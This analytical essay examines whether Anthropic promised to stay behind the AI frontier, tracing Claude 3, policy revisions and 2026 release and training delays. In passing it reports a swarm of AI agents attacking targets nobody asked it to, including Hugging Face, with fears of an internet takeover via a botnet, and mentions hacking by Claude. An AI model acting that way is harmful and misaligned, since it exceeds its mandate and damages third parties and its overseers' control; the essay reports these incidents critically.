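The test results were less impressive than the announcement suggested. Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which was a year old, and acknowledged in a footnote that a newer version had scored higher. GPT-4 Turbo, from November 2023, beat Opus on every test for which both had published results. It also led by 31.0 to 27.3 on a set of 267 word puzzles from The New York Times. Opus did best on GPQA, a set of science questions written so that searching the web is little help, but nobody had published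 a GPQA score for GPT-4 Turbo. Opus got about 50 per cent right on the first attempt, while people with doctorates in the relevant field get 65 to 75 per cent.

People who used Opus for real work often thought it was better than its test scores indicated, especially for programming. One researcher had written that it did not substantially advance the frontier. After a full day's use he or she still held that view, but now thought it advanced the frontier "at least a little". Opus was by some measures the best public model of its time, with a small lead.

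The most widely repeated version of the promise was that Anthropic would not "meaningfully" advance the frontier. Claude 3 arguably kept to that, but Anthropic's advertising implied that it had not. Participants in *Anthropic AI made the right call* disagreed about whether to count the advertising as evidence. One was inclined to ignore marketing, saying that a company's leaders and engineers often disagree with it. Another answered that nobody could hold Anthropic to anything if its own public statements were not evidence.

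A promise not to "meaningfully" advance the frontier would have done little to slow the race anyway. If two companies took turns releasing models, and each model beat the best public one by only 5 per cent, ten releases would move the frontier by 63 per cent (1.05^10 ≈ 1.63) without either company making a large jump.

Anthropic eventually gave a clearer answer in private, according to a participant in the LessWrong discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* who had asked the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at release. If that report is accurate, Anthropic did not consider itself bound by such a policy in 2024, and did not excuse the release of Claude 3 as only a small advance.

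### Who remembered a promise

The best-known witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says that Amodei gave Moskovitz the impression of a commitment "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about AI.) The post calls this Anthropic's general attitude around 2022 but "not a hard public commitment". Moskovitz's original statement is no longer online, though Ray Arnold, who helps run LessWrong, says he saw it. The date of the conversation with Amodei is unknown.

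Gwern's recollection is more useful because it has a date. He wrote in March 2024 that he had discussed the subject with Amodei at some length in late October 2022. He came away believing that Anthropic would train models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but give the public only "second-best models" and wait for another company to move first. The conversation took place after Anthropic had decided to hold Claude back and about a month before ChatGPT's release. No other outsider's account dates Anthropic's reasoning so firmly to a time before ChatGPT's success could have influenced it.

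Gwern wrote this about seventeen months later, when *Core views* and the release of two fairly weak Claude models could have shaped his memory. He also reported an impression and did not quote Amodei. Still, he and Moskovitz described much the same policy, and neither had an obvious reason to invent it. Amodei very probably told at least some people that Anthropic intended to let others advance the public frontier. It is much less certain whether he presented this as a promise or as the current plan.

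The rest of the evidence is hearsay. In November 2025 Mikhail Samin, an AI safety campaigner, published a critique arguing that Anthropic was untrustworthy unless its governance changed. He wrote that Nishad Singh, a former FTX executive, had formed the same impression as Moskovitz, and that Anthropic's leaders had made the promise to prospective employees too. Samin withheld his sources to protect them, so nobody else can assess what they said. But FTX had invested in Anthropic, so its executives could plausibly have discussed strategy with Amodei.

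Samin's critique originally included a remark, attributed to an Anthropic employee in early 2023, that the company wanted to be near the front of the pack but not at the actual front. A reader pointed out that the wording was Arnold's, from his summary of a private conversation he was recalling from memory. Samin checked with Arnold and removed the passage. Another reader recalled an employee saying that Anthropic meant to stay 18 or 24 months behind, but added that the employee later denied saying it.

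### Who denied it

Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic that tests its safety work, gave the most detailed denial. In *Anthropic AI made the right call* he wrote that he had talked regularly to senior staff before joining the company and had never heard any of them promise to stay behind the frontier. He had come across the rumour only once, from someone outside Anthropic who had heard it from another outsider. He thought it was an honest miscommunication that had grown as people passed it on.

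Another participant said that an Anthropic employee had confidently described the idea as widespread in 2022, the year before Hubinger joined, and privately sent Hubinger the employee's words. Hubinger replied that the participant had described those words inaccurately. He said that staff did say they wanted to think carefully about when to release models and to advance capabilities for the sake of safety, but that these were "general thoughts about strategy" and not commitments. Other employees told Arnold at a social event that staying off the frontier had perhaps been a priority in practice a couple of years earlier, but never an explicit policy.

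These denials support much of what outsiders believed. If holding back was once a priority in practice, outsiders had not imagined it, and the dispute is mostly about how firmly Anthropic had expressed it. Hubinger could report what senior staff said to him but not what Amodei said to investors. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* also quotes Hubinger's colleague Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who confirmed the aim but did not state a rule, saying that Anthropic wanted to avoid "making things worse (advancing capabilities, race dynamics, etc)".

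| Kind of evidence | Source | Content | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by the company | Anthropic, March 2023 | Claude's release followed a smaller gap | Explains one decision |
| Written by the company | RSP, September 2023 | Safeguards decide, whatever rivals have released | Leaves open whether earlier caution still applied |
| Named recollection | Moskovitz | A commitment not to "meaningfully advance the frontier" | Undated, and the original is offline |
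| Named recollection | Gwern | In October 2022, a plan to release only second-best models | Written down in 2024 |
| Named denial | Hubinger | Senior staff never told him of a promise | Cannot cover what investors heard |
| Hearsay | Samin, on Nishad Singh and applicants | The same assurance as Moskovitz | Unnamed sources |
| Hearsay | Unnamed staff, through other people | The idea was widespread in 2022, or was only a priority | Conflicting paraphrases |

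Some participants in *Anthropic AI made the right call* thought the exact words mattered less than Anthropic's silence. One set out three possibilities: staff spread the idea of a promise, they knew people believed it and let the belief stand, or they did not know. The second would be a fault even if nobody lied, because the belief helped Anthropic with investors and with engineers who did not want to work for a company that was racing. The third is hard to maintain after March 2024, when the dispute was public and Anthropic employees were taking part in it.

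One person who joined the same discussion late had little sympathy for those who felt deceived. They doubted that any company with hundreds of staff and billions of dollars of investment would keep such a commitment for long, even if its leaders had made it sincerely.

### From Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4

Anthropic's later releases made it harder to argue that the company was holding back. It launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, less than four months after Claude 3. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, the new model solved 64 per cent of programming problems, compared with 38 per cent for Claude 3 Opus. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, Britain's AI safety institute tested a nearly finished version before release, and METR, an independent evaluator, took an initial look.

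The debate about that launch mostly concerned the RSP. Anthropic had promised to repeat its full set of danger tests whenever "effective compute" rose fourfold. Effective compute is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached that threshold. A participant in the discussion *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* thought the threshold must be too high if a model could improve so much at programming without triggering the tests. The objection takes the RSP's approach for granted, since it concerns whether Anthropic had tested the model enough, not whether the model was ahead of its rivals.

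In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied ASL-3 safeguards. These include tighter security against theft of the model and stronger measures against misuse, especially by people seeking to make weapons. Anthropic had not shown that Opus 4 was dangerous enough to require them, but it could not rule this out. It took on the extra expense and work because of its own policy, the RSP, which is decent evidence that the policy affected its conduct. The policy did not prevent Anthropic from releasing its most capable model to the public, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed under the same safeguards that autumn.

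Anthropic also dropped a written commitment in October 2024. In its 2023 policy, it had promised to define its tests for ASL-4 before training any model at ASL-3, the level below. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, an article about the Opus 4 launch, suggested that the company had abandoned one of its earliest promises. A correction to the article noted that Anthropic had discussed the change in a marked-up document linked from its page of past versions of the policy, though the page did not highlight it.

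Samin's critique listed two more changes. Anthropic had removed a commitment to manage its finances so that it could afford to pause training, and he found no announcement of this. A week before launching Opus 4, Anthropic also narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees with access to the systems that process the model. Anthropic revised the policy more heavily in 2026. But readers can compare versions of a written policy to see what was removed, which they cannot do with whatever Amodei told Moskovitz in conversation. That is a strong reason to prefer the RSP, even with its revisions.

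### Replies to the 2025 critique

Hatfield-Dodds replied to Samin on LessWrong. He wrote that he had a good deal of private information pointing in very different directions, and that he knew some of Samin's sources had lied about Anthropic before. He said he accepted some of the facts but strongly disagreed with the framing, and that he kept a written list of things that would make him resign. Readers fairly complained that they could not check most of this, though they could not check the claims from Samin's unnamed sources either.

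Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who disclosed that most of his wealth was in OpenAI shares, objected that Samin had not distinguished deception from a change of mind. He argued that leaders of AI companies sometimes have to revise their plans, and that a gap between an old statement and a new action does not show whether they were deceptive or changed their minds. Samin thought a company should at least say so when events have changed its policy.

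One person who replied thought it was probably good that Anthropic had pushed the frontier and that many arguments against doing so were wrong, but also thought that Anthropic's leaders had been either dishonest or negligently poor at predicting their own behaviour. People on each side tended to hold only one of these views. Much of the argument about Claude 3 did not separate the question of whether Anthropic was right to release the model from the question of whether it had misled people about its plans.

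### The case for being at the frontier

Anthropic mainly defends its conduct by arguing that safety research needs frontier models, partly because many of the most serious dangers might appear only in systems close to human ability. That is a reason to train such models, but not to sell them. *Core views* also says that Anthropic wanted to build an organisation that knew how to put new safety methods into real products quickly. This requires having products, but they need not be the best on the market.

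Anthropic had a financial reason not to stay behind the frontier. Investors will pay for frontier training only if they expect customers, and the small share of Y Combinator startups using Anthropic's models in 2023 suggests that a second-best model sells poorly. If Anthropic had always waited for its rivals, it might soon have been unable to afford the research that justified its existence. By 2024, keeping a promise to stay behind would have cost far more than the 2022 delay did, which would have made it a much stronger signal of restraint.

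The other part of the defence is that rivals have more reason to copy the safety practices of a serious competitor than those of a research group with an obsolete model. The opening post of *Anthropic AI made the right call* also argued that competition could reduce total investment. If OpenAI alone had the best model, investors might give it X billion dollars in the hope of monopoly profits. If several companies were at the same level, OpenAI and Anthropic might get a third of that each, or two-thirds in total. These figures are only illustrative. The huge sums both companies have since raised make the argument look weak, although nobody knows what a lone leader would have raised.

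Critics thought Anthropic could have stayed in the race and done more to slow it. A participant in the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3* wanted the company to call for a worldwide pause enforced by governments, seek agreements with other developers and warn politicians that AI might soon automate office work. Others worried that OpenAI might respond to losing customers by moving faster and testing less. Most respondents to a LessWrong poll did not think releasing Claude 3 had increased the risk from AI, but some of them still thought breaking a commitment would be serious in itself.

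### A change of policy or of circumstances

ChatGPT's release clearly reduced what Anthropic could achieve by waiting. By March 2024 the public knew what large language models could do, and Google and OpenAI were competing hard, so withholding Claude 3 would have given the world very little extra time.

But a rule against moving the public frontier still applies after a race begins. A company can follow it by letting competitors go first, which is easier when there are many of them. Anthropic could have kept Opus for internal research until OpenAI released something clearly better, which is how Gwern had understood the plan. So changed circumstances fully explain the launch of Claude 3 only if Anthropic's purpose in 2022 was to avoid starting the race, as Amodei says now. If its purpose was to avoid showing competitors anything new, as *Core views* suggests, then the launch was a change of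 policy.

Anthropic seems to have had a sincere but informal intention to let others move the public frontier, which Amodei described to some people firmly enough that they took it for a commitment. The race probably made that intention harder to keep and less useful, and the RSP gave the company a different test that it could defend on safety grounds. The evidence does not establish that Anthropic broke an explicit promise, but it does support the complaint that the company let an old understanding lapse without telling the people who had relied on it, some of whom had invested in the company or gone to work there.

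## How Anthropic has traded speed against caution in 2026

If Amodei's account of 2022 is right, Anthropic would later be expected to hold back a model that was ahead of its rivals' and to release it once a rival had released its own. The year 2026 is a good test because by then Anthropic had some of the strongest models in the world, customers who wanted them, and competitors only a few months behind.

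### The promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic issued a third version of its RSP. The new version dropped the company's commitment to slow down or stop if it could not give enough assurance about the risks, even if no other company did the same. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Amodei later defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

Amodei (2026) explained this reasoning further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay of 12 September. He wrote that declining to build AI either deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian powers, but that if companies slowed down together, they could do vital safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A company that stops alone has no such protection, like the player who holds back while the other releases in the prisoner's dilemma Amodei used to explain the 2022 decision.

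Flexibility is reasonable in a policy written in 2023, when Anthropic had to guess what dangerous models would look like. But it also removes the penalty for breaking a public promise, and that penalty was much of what made the commitment informative. After February, people had to judge whether Anthropic would hold back mainly by its actions.

### Mythos, February to June

Anthropic had its first Mythos-class models in the same month, and they were good enough at attacking computer systems that it did not want to sell them to everyone. According to Amodei's account, reported in *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), Anthropic first released the models to a small group of partners working on cyber defence, then released them generally in June, about four months after it first had them, when stronger cyber safeguards were ready.

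Amodei said that Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If Mythos was six months ahead of its rivals in February, a four-month delay used up two-thirds of the lead, or four-fifths if it was five months ahead. Both lead lengths are guesses, and Amodei is an interested party.

Anthropic gave up its lead in the market but not necessarily in research. While customers waited, its staff could presumably use the models, as they had used Claude in 2022, and build on them.

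The wait also helped outsiders more than the one in 2022, when hardly anyone outside Anthropic knew they had extra time. The Mythos partners could look for weaknesses in their systems with a tool that attackers did not yet have. Their head start was short, as the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at cyber exploits by October, according to Anthropic.

An ordinary company might have delayed Mythos too, because a developer whose product helps people break into banks or hospitals can expect lawsuits and angry governments, whatever it thinks about AI safety. Mowshowitz thought other legitimate considerations had forced several of the decisions Amodei was proud of, sometimes in ways the public could not see, though he did not say Mythos was one of them. The delay is therefore better evidence that Anthropic takes a specific danger seriously than that it is unusually willing to give up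 an advantage.

### A call to slow down, and a rival's success

Amodei gave two reasons for his September call to slow the whole industry. First, AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors (recursive self-improvement). Second, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

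He proposed three steps, and Anthropic committed to only one without waiting for anyone else. It would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees so they could check whether the company kept its safety commitments. The other two were agreements among companies in democratic countries, which he said would need government support for legal reasons, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He added that pacing did not mean halting model training.

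Amodei wrote in the essay that slowing AI had made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the extra time well. He said the models of that period were too weak to show the dangers that matter now, and compared working on them to "trying to study the psychology of humans by performing experiments on bacteria". This fits awkwardly with what he had told Kamath seven months earlier, that launching Claude in 2022 would have left too little time to build AI safely. The two views are compatible if starting the race later also delays dangerous models, since the extra months would then be useful at the end, but they are harder to reconcile if those months were supposed to help in 2022 itself.

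OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, nine days before the essay. Six days after the essay, Reuters reported, citing three sources, that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter Astra. The Straits Times carried the full report as *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026). Some investors had begun to doubt Anthropic's position as the leading supplier of AI to businesses. Astra accounted for about 13 per cent of the business spending on AI that the expense platform Ramp tracked, against about 8 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable. On OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, customers had spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years.

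Anthropic still had much more revenue than OpenAI. By the end of July, its sales were running at more than $65 billion a year, while OpenAI's had passed $40 billion. That lead explains why Karpf (2026), writing in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* only a day before the Reuters report, said Anthropic was winning the race. Karpf doubted that the industry should police itself, and thought a contest for market share and investors' money was the worst possible way to develop AI.

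The reported plan did not contradict the essay, because Amodei had asked companies to improve their models more slowly, not to withhold those they had already built. One of Reuters' sources also said that Anthropic was evaluating the new model's safety before deciding, so the report is not evidence that it cut its testing. But within a week of asking the industry to slow down, Anthropic was considering launching a model because a rival had gained customers, which is how companies behave in a race.

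### The October prospectus

Anthropic warned in its October prospectus that delaying models could slow it relative to its rivals. Companies list almost every conceivable risk in such documents, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic intended to do. But it shows that the company expected delays to have drawbacks and wanted shareholders to know.

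Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that the core of Anthropic's business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company expected to lose to its rivals if it failed. In September Amodei had written that recursive self-improvement must be "pursued very carefully, if at all". In November he asked for speed limits to prevent "full" recursive self-improvement. The word "full" leaves Anthropic free to automate much of its research, which makes the plan easier to reconcile with his call for limits. But a company whose business depends on that automation has a strong reason to go as close to the limit as it can.

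Shareholders would find it difficult to force Anthropic to go faster. Mowshowitz found that the founders would largely control the company through a special class of shares and, together with employees, could overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a governance body that would otherwise gain influence as founders left. With $131 billion on hand, Anthropic could also afford to fall behind for a while, so whether it ever does is mostly up to the founders.

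### What Anthropic delayed in November

Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined the laws he wanted for frontier AI and the steps Anthropic had already taken. Some news reports conflated these steps. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) described a six-week delay to a model's public release. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reported more precisely that Anthropic had delayed the start of pretraining by six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge quantities of text, so customers will probably not see the model for some time after it begins.

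The company intended to use the time to protect the model's weights, the learned numbers a thief would need to copy it, and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as people intend. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

Anthropic had separately paused the general release of new frontier models, which delayed some launches. It was waiting for better misuse classifiers, programs that screen users' requests and a model's replies. CyberScoop quoted Amodei as saying the existing classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require". This pause is closer to the 2022 decision than the six-week delay is, because it affected models that Anthropic planned to release to customers.

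Anthropic also limited its own employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at improving later ones. Amodei wanted a law to impose a similar wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a significantly stronger model could help build the next. Anthropic's trial wait is about a sixth to a quarter as long.

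These limits on internal use are new. In 2022, and probably with Mythos, Anthropic kept its best model from the public but could use it freely for research. That freedom mattered less when models contributed little to research. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported an estimate by the evaluator METR that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with much of the gain due to AI. A company in that position builds its lead partly by using its own models, so restricting them internally may set it back more than keeping them from customers.

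Amodei called six weeks "very substantial", since leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Losing six weeks would cut a three-month lead roughly in half. If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic makes as much progress in six weeks as it did in twelve weeks a year earlier.

Researchers may finish the new model less than six weeks late, because they can improve their training methods while they wait. But Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders from the teams that build its models. These moves could slow the company for much longer if those people stay in their new jobs.

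Investors did not seem to expect the delay to do serious damage. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 per cent when trading opened after the announcement and closed up 15.9 per cent. However, the rise may have had little to do with the delay, because there were also unconfirmed rumours that Anthropic had found a way to use AI to defeat encryption. Some buyers may also have thought that a reputation for safety would bring in customers, as Jack Clark had bet years before.

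The delay could be partly a response to critics. On the day of Anthropic's market debut, more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters called for a ban on recursive self-improvement, and a few days earlier the Center for AI Safety had published a statement that Anthropic was not a safe AI company. But the delay would be a fairly expensive response, and training had been due to start in November, so Anthropic may have been considering the delay before the protest.

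### Three delays compared

The table sets the 2022 decision beside the Mythos delay and the delay to pretraining.

| | First Claude, 2022 | Mythos-class models, 2026 | Next generation, 2026–27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Anthropic delayed | Any release | General release | The start of pretraining |
| Reason given | Safety research; in later accounts, doubts about safety and fear of starting a race | Cyber safeguards were not ready | Better protection of the weights, better alignment |
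| Length | About six months from the decision | About four months | At least six weeks |
| Who had access meanwhile | Staff, later a few partner companies | A small group of cyber defence partners, and presumably staff | Nobody, as the model did not exist |
| Did Anthropic lead? | Yes, by its own account | Yes, by several months in Amodei's estimate | It was among the leaders, with rivals a few months away at most |
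| Cost | Probably the lead in consumer AI, according to Amodei | Much of its lead, according to Amodei | Six weeks, and perhaps more from moving staff |
| What ended the wait | ChatGPT's launch and a smaller gap to public models | Stronger cyber safeguards | Still running in early December; depends on progress by January |

In 2022 Anthropic wanted to avoid showing people what a chatbot could do, but by 2026 this was widely known. That year Anthropic let selected outsiders use Mythos and made general release depend on safeguards against a particular kind of harm.

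In 2022, Anthropic could do nothing to make a launch less likely to start a race, so it waited until OpenAI launched. With Mythos, it could build the missing safeguards itself and release the model when they were ready. Knowing about the 2022 decision would therefore have helped someone predict that Anthropic would hold Mythos back, but not for how long.

Outsiders can also check a named safeguard more easily than a fear about how competitors will react. For example, they can test whether a classifier blocks requests for help with hacking. Anthropic still decides how good the classifier has to be, and it could lower that standard to launch sooner. But METR, SecureBio and Accenture now have evaluators inside the company who may notice if it does.

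Anthropic kept quiet in 2022 because publicity might have made other companies hurry, but it announced its November 2026 delay prominently. CyberScoop reported that Amodei meant to nudge competitors towards calling for a larger halt. That tactic is sensible if other companies would also slow down once they could trust their rivals to do the same. Restraint might build that trust if evaluators can confirm it, but not if it is secret. Amodei also suggested, according to CyberScoop, that Anthropic would not hold back alone while competitors overtook it.

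### Calvin's charges and Amodei's reply

The fullest public argument about Anthropic's choices took place in October. On 19 October, Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer at the advocacy group Encode AI, wrote that Anthropic had not addressed the central issue when it responded to criticism of its leaked draft AI law. He also listed nine things the company had done. Amodei answered on 21 October.

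| Calvin's charges | Amodei's answer, as Mowshowitz summarised it |
|---|---|
| A team designing its own chips, $500 billion in computing deals, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, and Claude "leading" 26 per cent of AI development tasks | Ordinary business that predates the September call |
| The RSP without a commitment to stop alone, and a weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding rules on internal use | Anthropic needed flexibility |
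| A letter to Congress that blamed hacking by Claude on a misconfiguration, the comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and the draft law, which would override many state rules | Anthropic could have handled these better |

Amodei replied with his own list of nine decisions that he said had helped safety and cost Anthropic money. The company had supported SB 53, a California AI safety law, when regulation was unpopular, and had argued for a stronger version than the one that passed. It had put such strict safeguards against biological weapons on its models, he said, that biologists joked about them and competitors used them as a selling point against Anthropic. It had delayed Mythos, refused to sell to companies under Chinese control, supported limits on chip exports and clashed with the US Department of War. He also listed an essay on AI policy, Anthropic's long safety reports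 and a recent gift of 5 per cent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

Calvin's list showed that Anthropic was investing enormous sums to stay at the front and had removed a rule that might have obliged it to stop. Amodei's list showed that it often gave up money, customers or political goodwill. Anthropic apparently did all of this at once. Amodei's remark that some of Calvin's examples predate the September essay is a fair answer to the charge of hypocrisy, but a computing deal that a company signed before calling for a slowdown still supplies computers afterwards.

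Calvin complained that no binding rule prevented Anthropic from deploying a risky model among its own staff. By the end of November, Anthropic had restricted one such model even without such a rule. It was more cautious than its written rules required, as it had been with Mythos a few months after the RSP change. This voluntary caution deserves credit, but Anthropic can end it without breaking any promise.

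Amodei also defended the overall strategy. He wrote that he had repeatedly learned that the forces behind the race to the top were "hugely more effective" when the company applying them was at the frontier. In the November essay he acknowledged "a real tension", since a leading company does more to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field.

Amodei's best example was hiring. When a candidate joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few such messages, he wrote, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Anthropic needs to be an attractive employer for this to work, and few researchers would choose one with obsolete models. It is much less obvious that it needs the best model. Amodei conceded in a footnote that the race to the top still works for a company that isn't leading,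 though less powerfully.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, argued from this concession that if Anthropic can influence others from second place or a tie for first, it gains less by pushing the frontier forward. He also thought Anthropic's safety standard, the "top" in "race to the top", was still badly inadequate. In his view, Anthropic was inducing other companies to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which was a poor trade.

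### A former employee's account

Shaya Zarkesh joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, and later led an internal research infrastructure team. Zarkesh left about three months before writing *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), which gives as one reason a lack of confidence that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

Zarkesh describes three stages in Anthropic's strategy. The company was at first unsure whether it should do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it. Eventually people there came to think it was desirable, not just acceptable, to advance towards recursive self-improvement. Zarkesh arrived seven months after Claude 3 and so did not witness the early part of this, but the middle stage closely resembles what Gwern and Moskovitz remembered.

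Zarkesh's letter describes Amodei as driven by an immense care for the world and does not accuse the company's leaders of cynicism. It blames a line of reasoning that well-meaning people find hard to resist. If you believe that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good, then keeping it ahead looks altruistic, and each compromise that keeps it ahead becomes easier to defend. Zarkesh was disturbed by how strong the case had to be before Anthropic would risk falling behind.

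Zarkesh gave two examples of safety policies that Anthropic had dropped under competitive pressure. It had removed its commitment to pause, and it had reversed its decision to stop offering zero data retention, an arrangement under which it keeps no record of a business customer's exchanges with its models. Keeping records presumably makes misuse easier to find, but many businesses dislike it, and Mowshowitz named data retention as one of the problems that had hurt Claude Fable in the third quarter.

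The letter also argues that Anthropic's reasoning distorts its view of other companies. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier partly by saying that it does not trust anyone else to lead, so a better opinion of OpenAI would weaken its case for moving fast. Zarkesh worried that this would make agreements to slow down harder to reach. OpenAI had recently published figures on how well its underlying models predict text, which laboratories normally guard closely, without any assurance that others would do the same. Zarkesh called this an olive branch, but acknowledged that OpenAI might favour a slowdown based on those figures because it would benefit from one.

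Zarkesh's letter quotes no documents or meetings, and a former employee who has concluded that the company does harm may remember its internal debates less charitably than before. But in the current version of the letter, which first appeared on 26 November and was updated on 1 December, Zarkesh gives Anthropic a great deal of credit for the evaluators, the delay to pretraining and the transfer of researchers to safety work. Zarkesh still thought that Anthropic had significantly accelerated the race.

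### Shortening a lead and losing one

A company that waits shortens its lead if it is still ahead or level at the end, and loses it if a rival passes. Amodei's evidence is mostly about Anthropic giving up revenue. The Mythos delay is the clearest case on his list of the company giving up time, and even there he spoke of losing a "chunk" of the lead. In the November essay, he likewise wrote that Anthropic had at many points given up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead".

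Calvin's evidence suggests that Anthropic is very reluctant to lose its lead, though it does not show that Anthropic would refuse to. The comment about second place expresses this reluctance most directly, but Amodei has partly taken it back. The RSP change is stronger evidence. Under the old commitment, Anthropic might have had to stop while others continued, and so could have lost its lead. It chose to remove that obligation. Amodei still writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe AI could not be built safely, but this depends on his own judgement, not on a test that someone else could apply.

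Anthropic probably lost a lead in consumer chatbots by delaying in 2022, but it didn't know at the time how valuable that lead was. Its actions in autumn 2026 better show how it behaves when it knows the stakes. After Astra took business from it, Anthropic reportedly considered responding with a new model. It then paused some launches and delayed its next training run, though it was still under pressure from OpenAI. This is the year's best evidence that Anthropic will accept a real risk of falling behind, although the only period it fixed in advance was six weeks.

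*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, calls Amodei's essay a step in the right direction but argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The group wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate. But it also thinks that if China refused a deal and was determined to race, development should resume as slowly as possible without losing to China. Lifland and Amodei therefore agree that some leads are too important to give up. Amodei makes this argument about authoritarian states, but Anthropic's resistance to falling behind has usually concerned OpenAI, a US competitor that has also called for a slowdown.

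The delay to pretraining could be a harder test. Amodei's condition for ending it covers safety and security but not what rivals are doing. If another company releases a clearly better model before Anthropic is satisfied, Anthropic will have to choose between keeping to that condition and keeping its place at the frontier.
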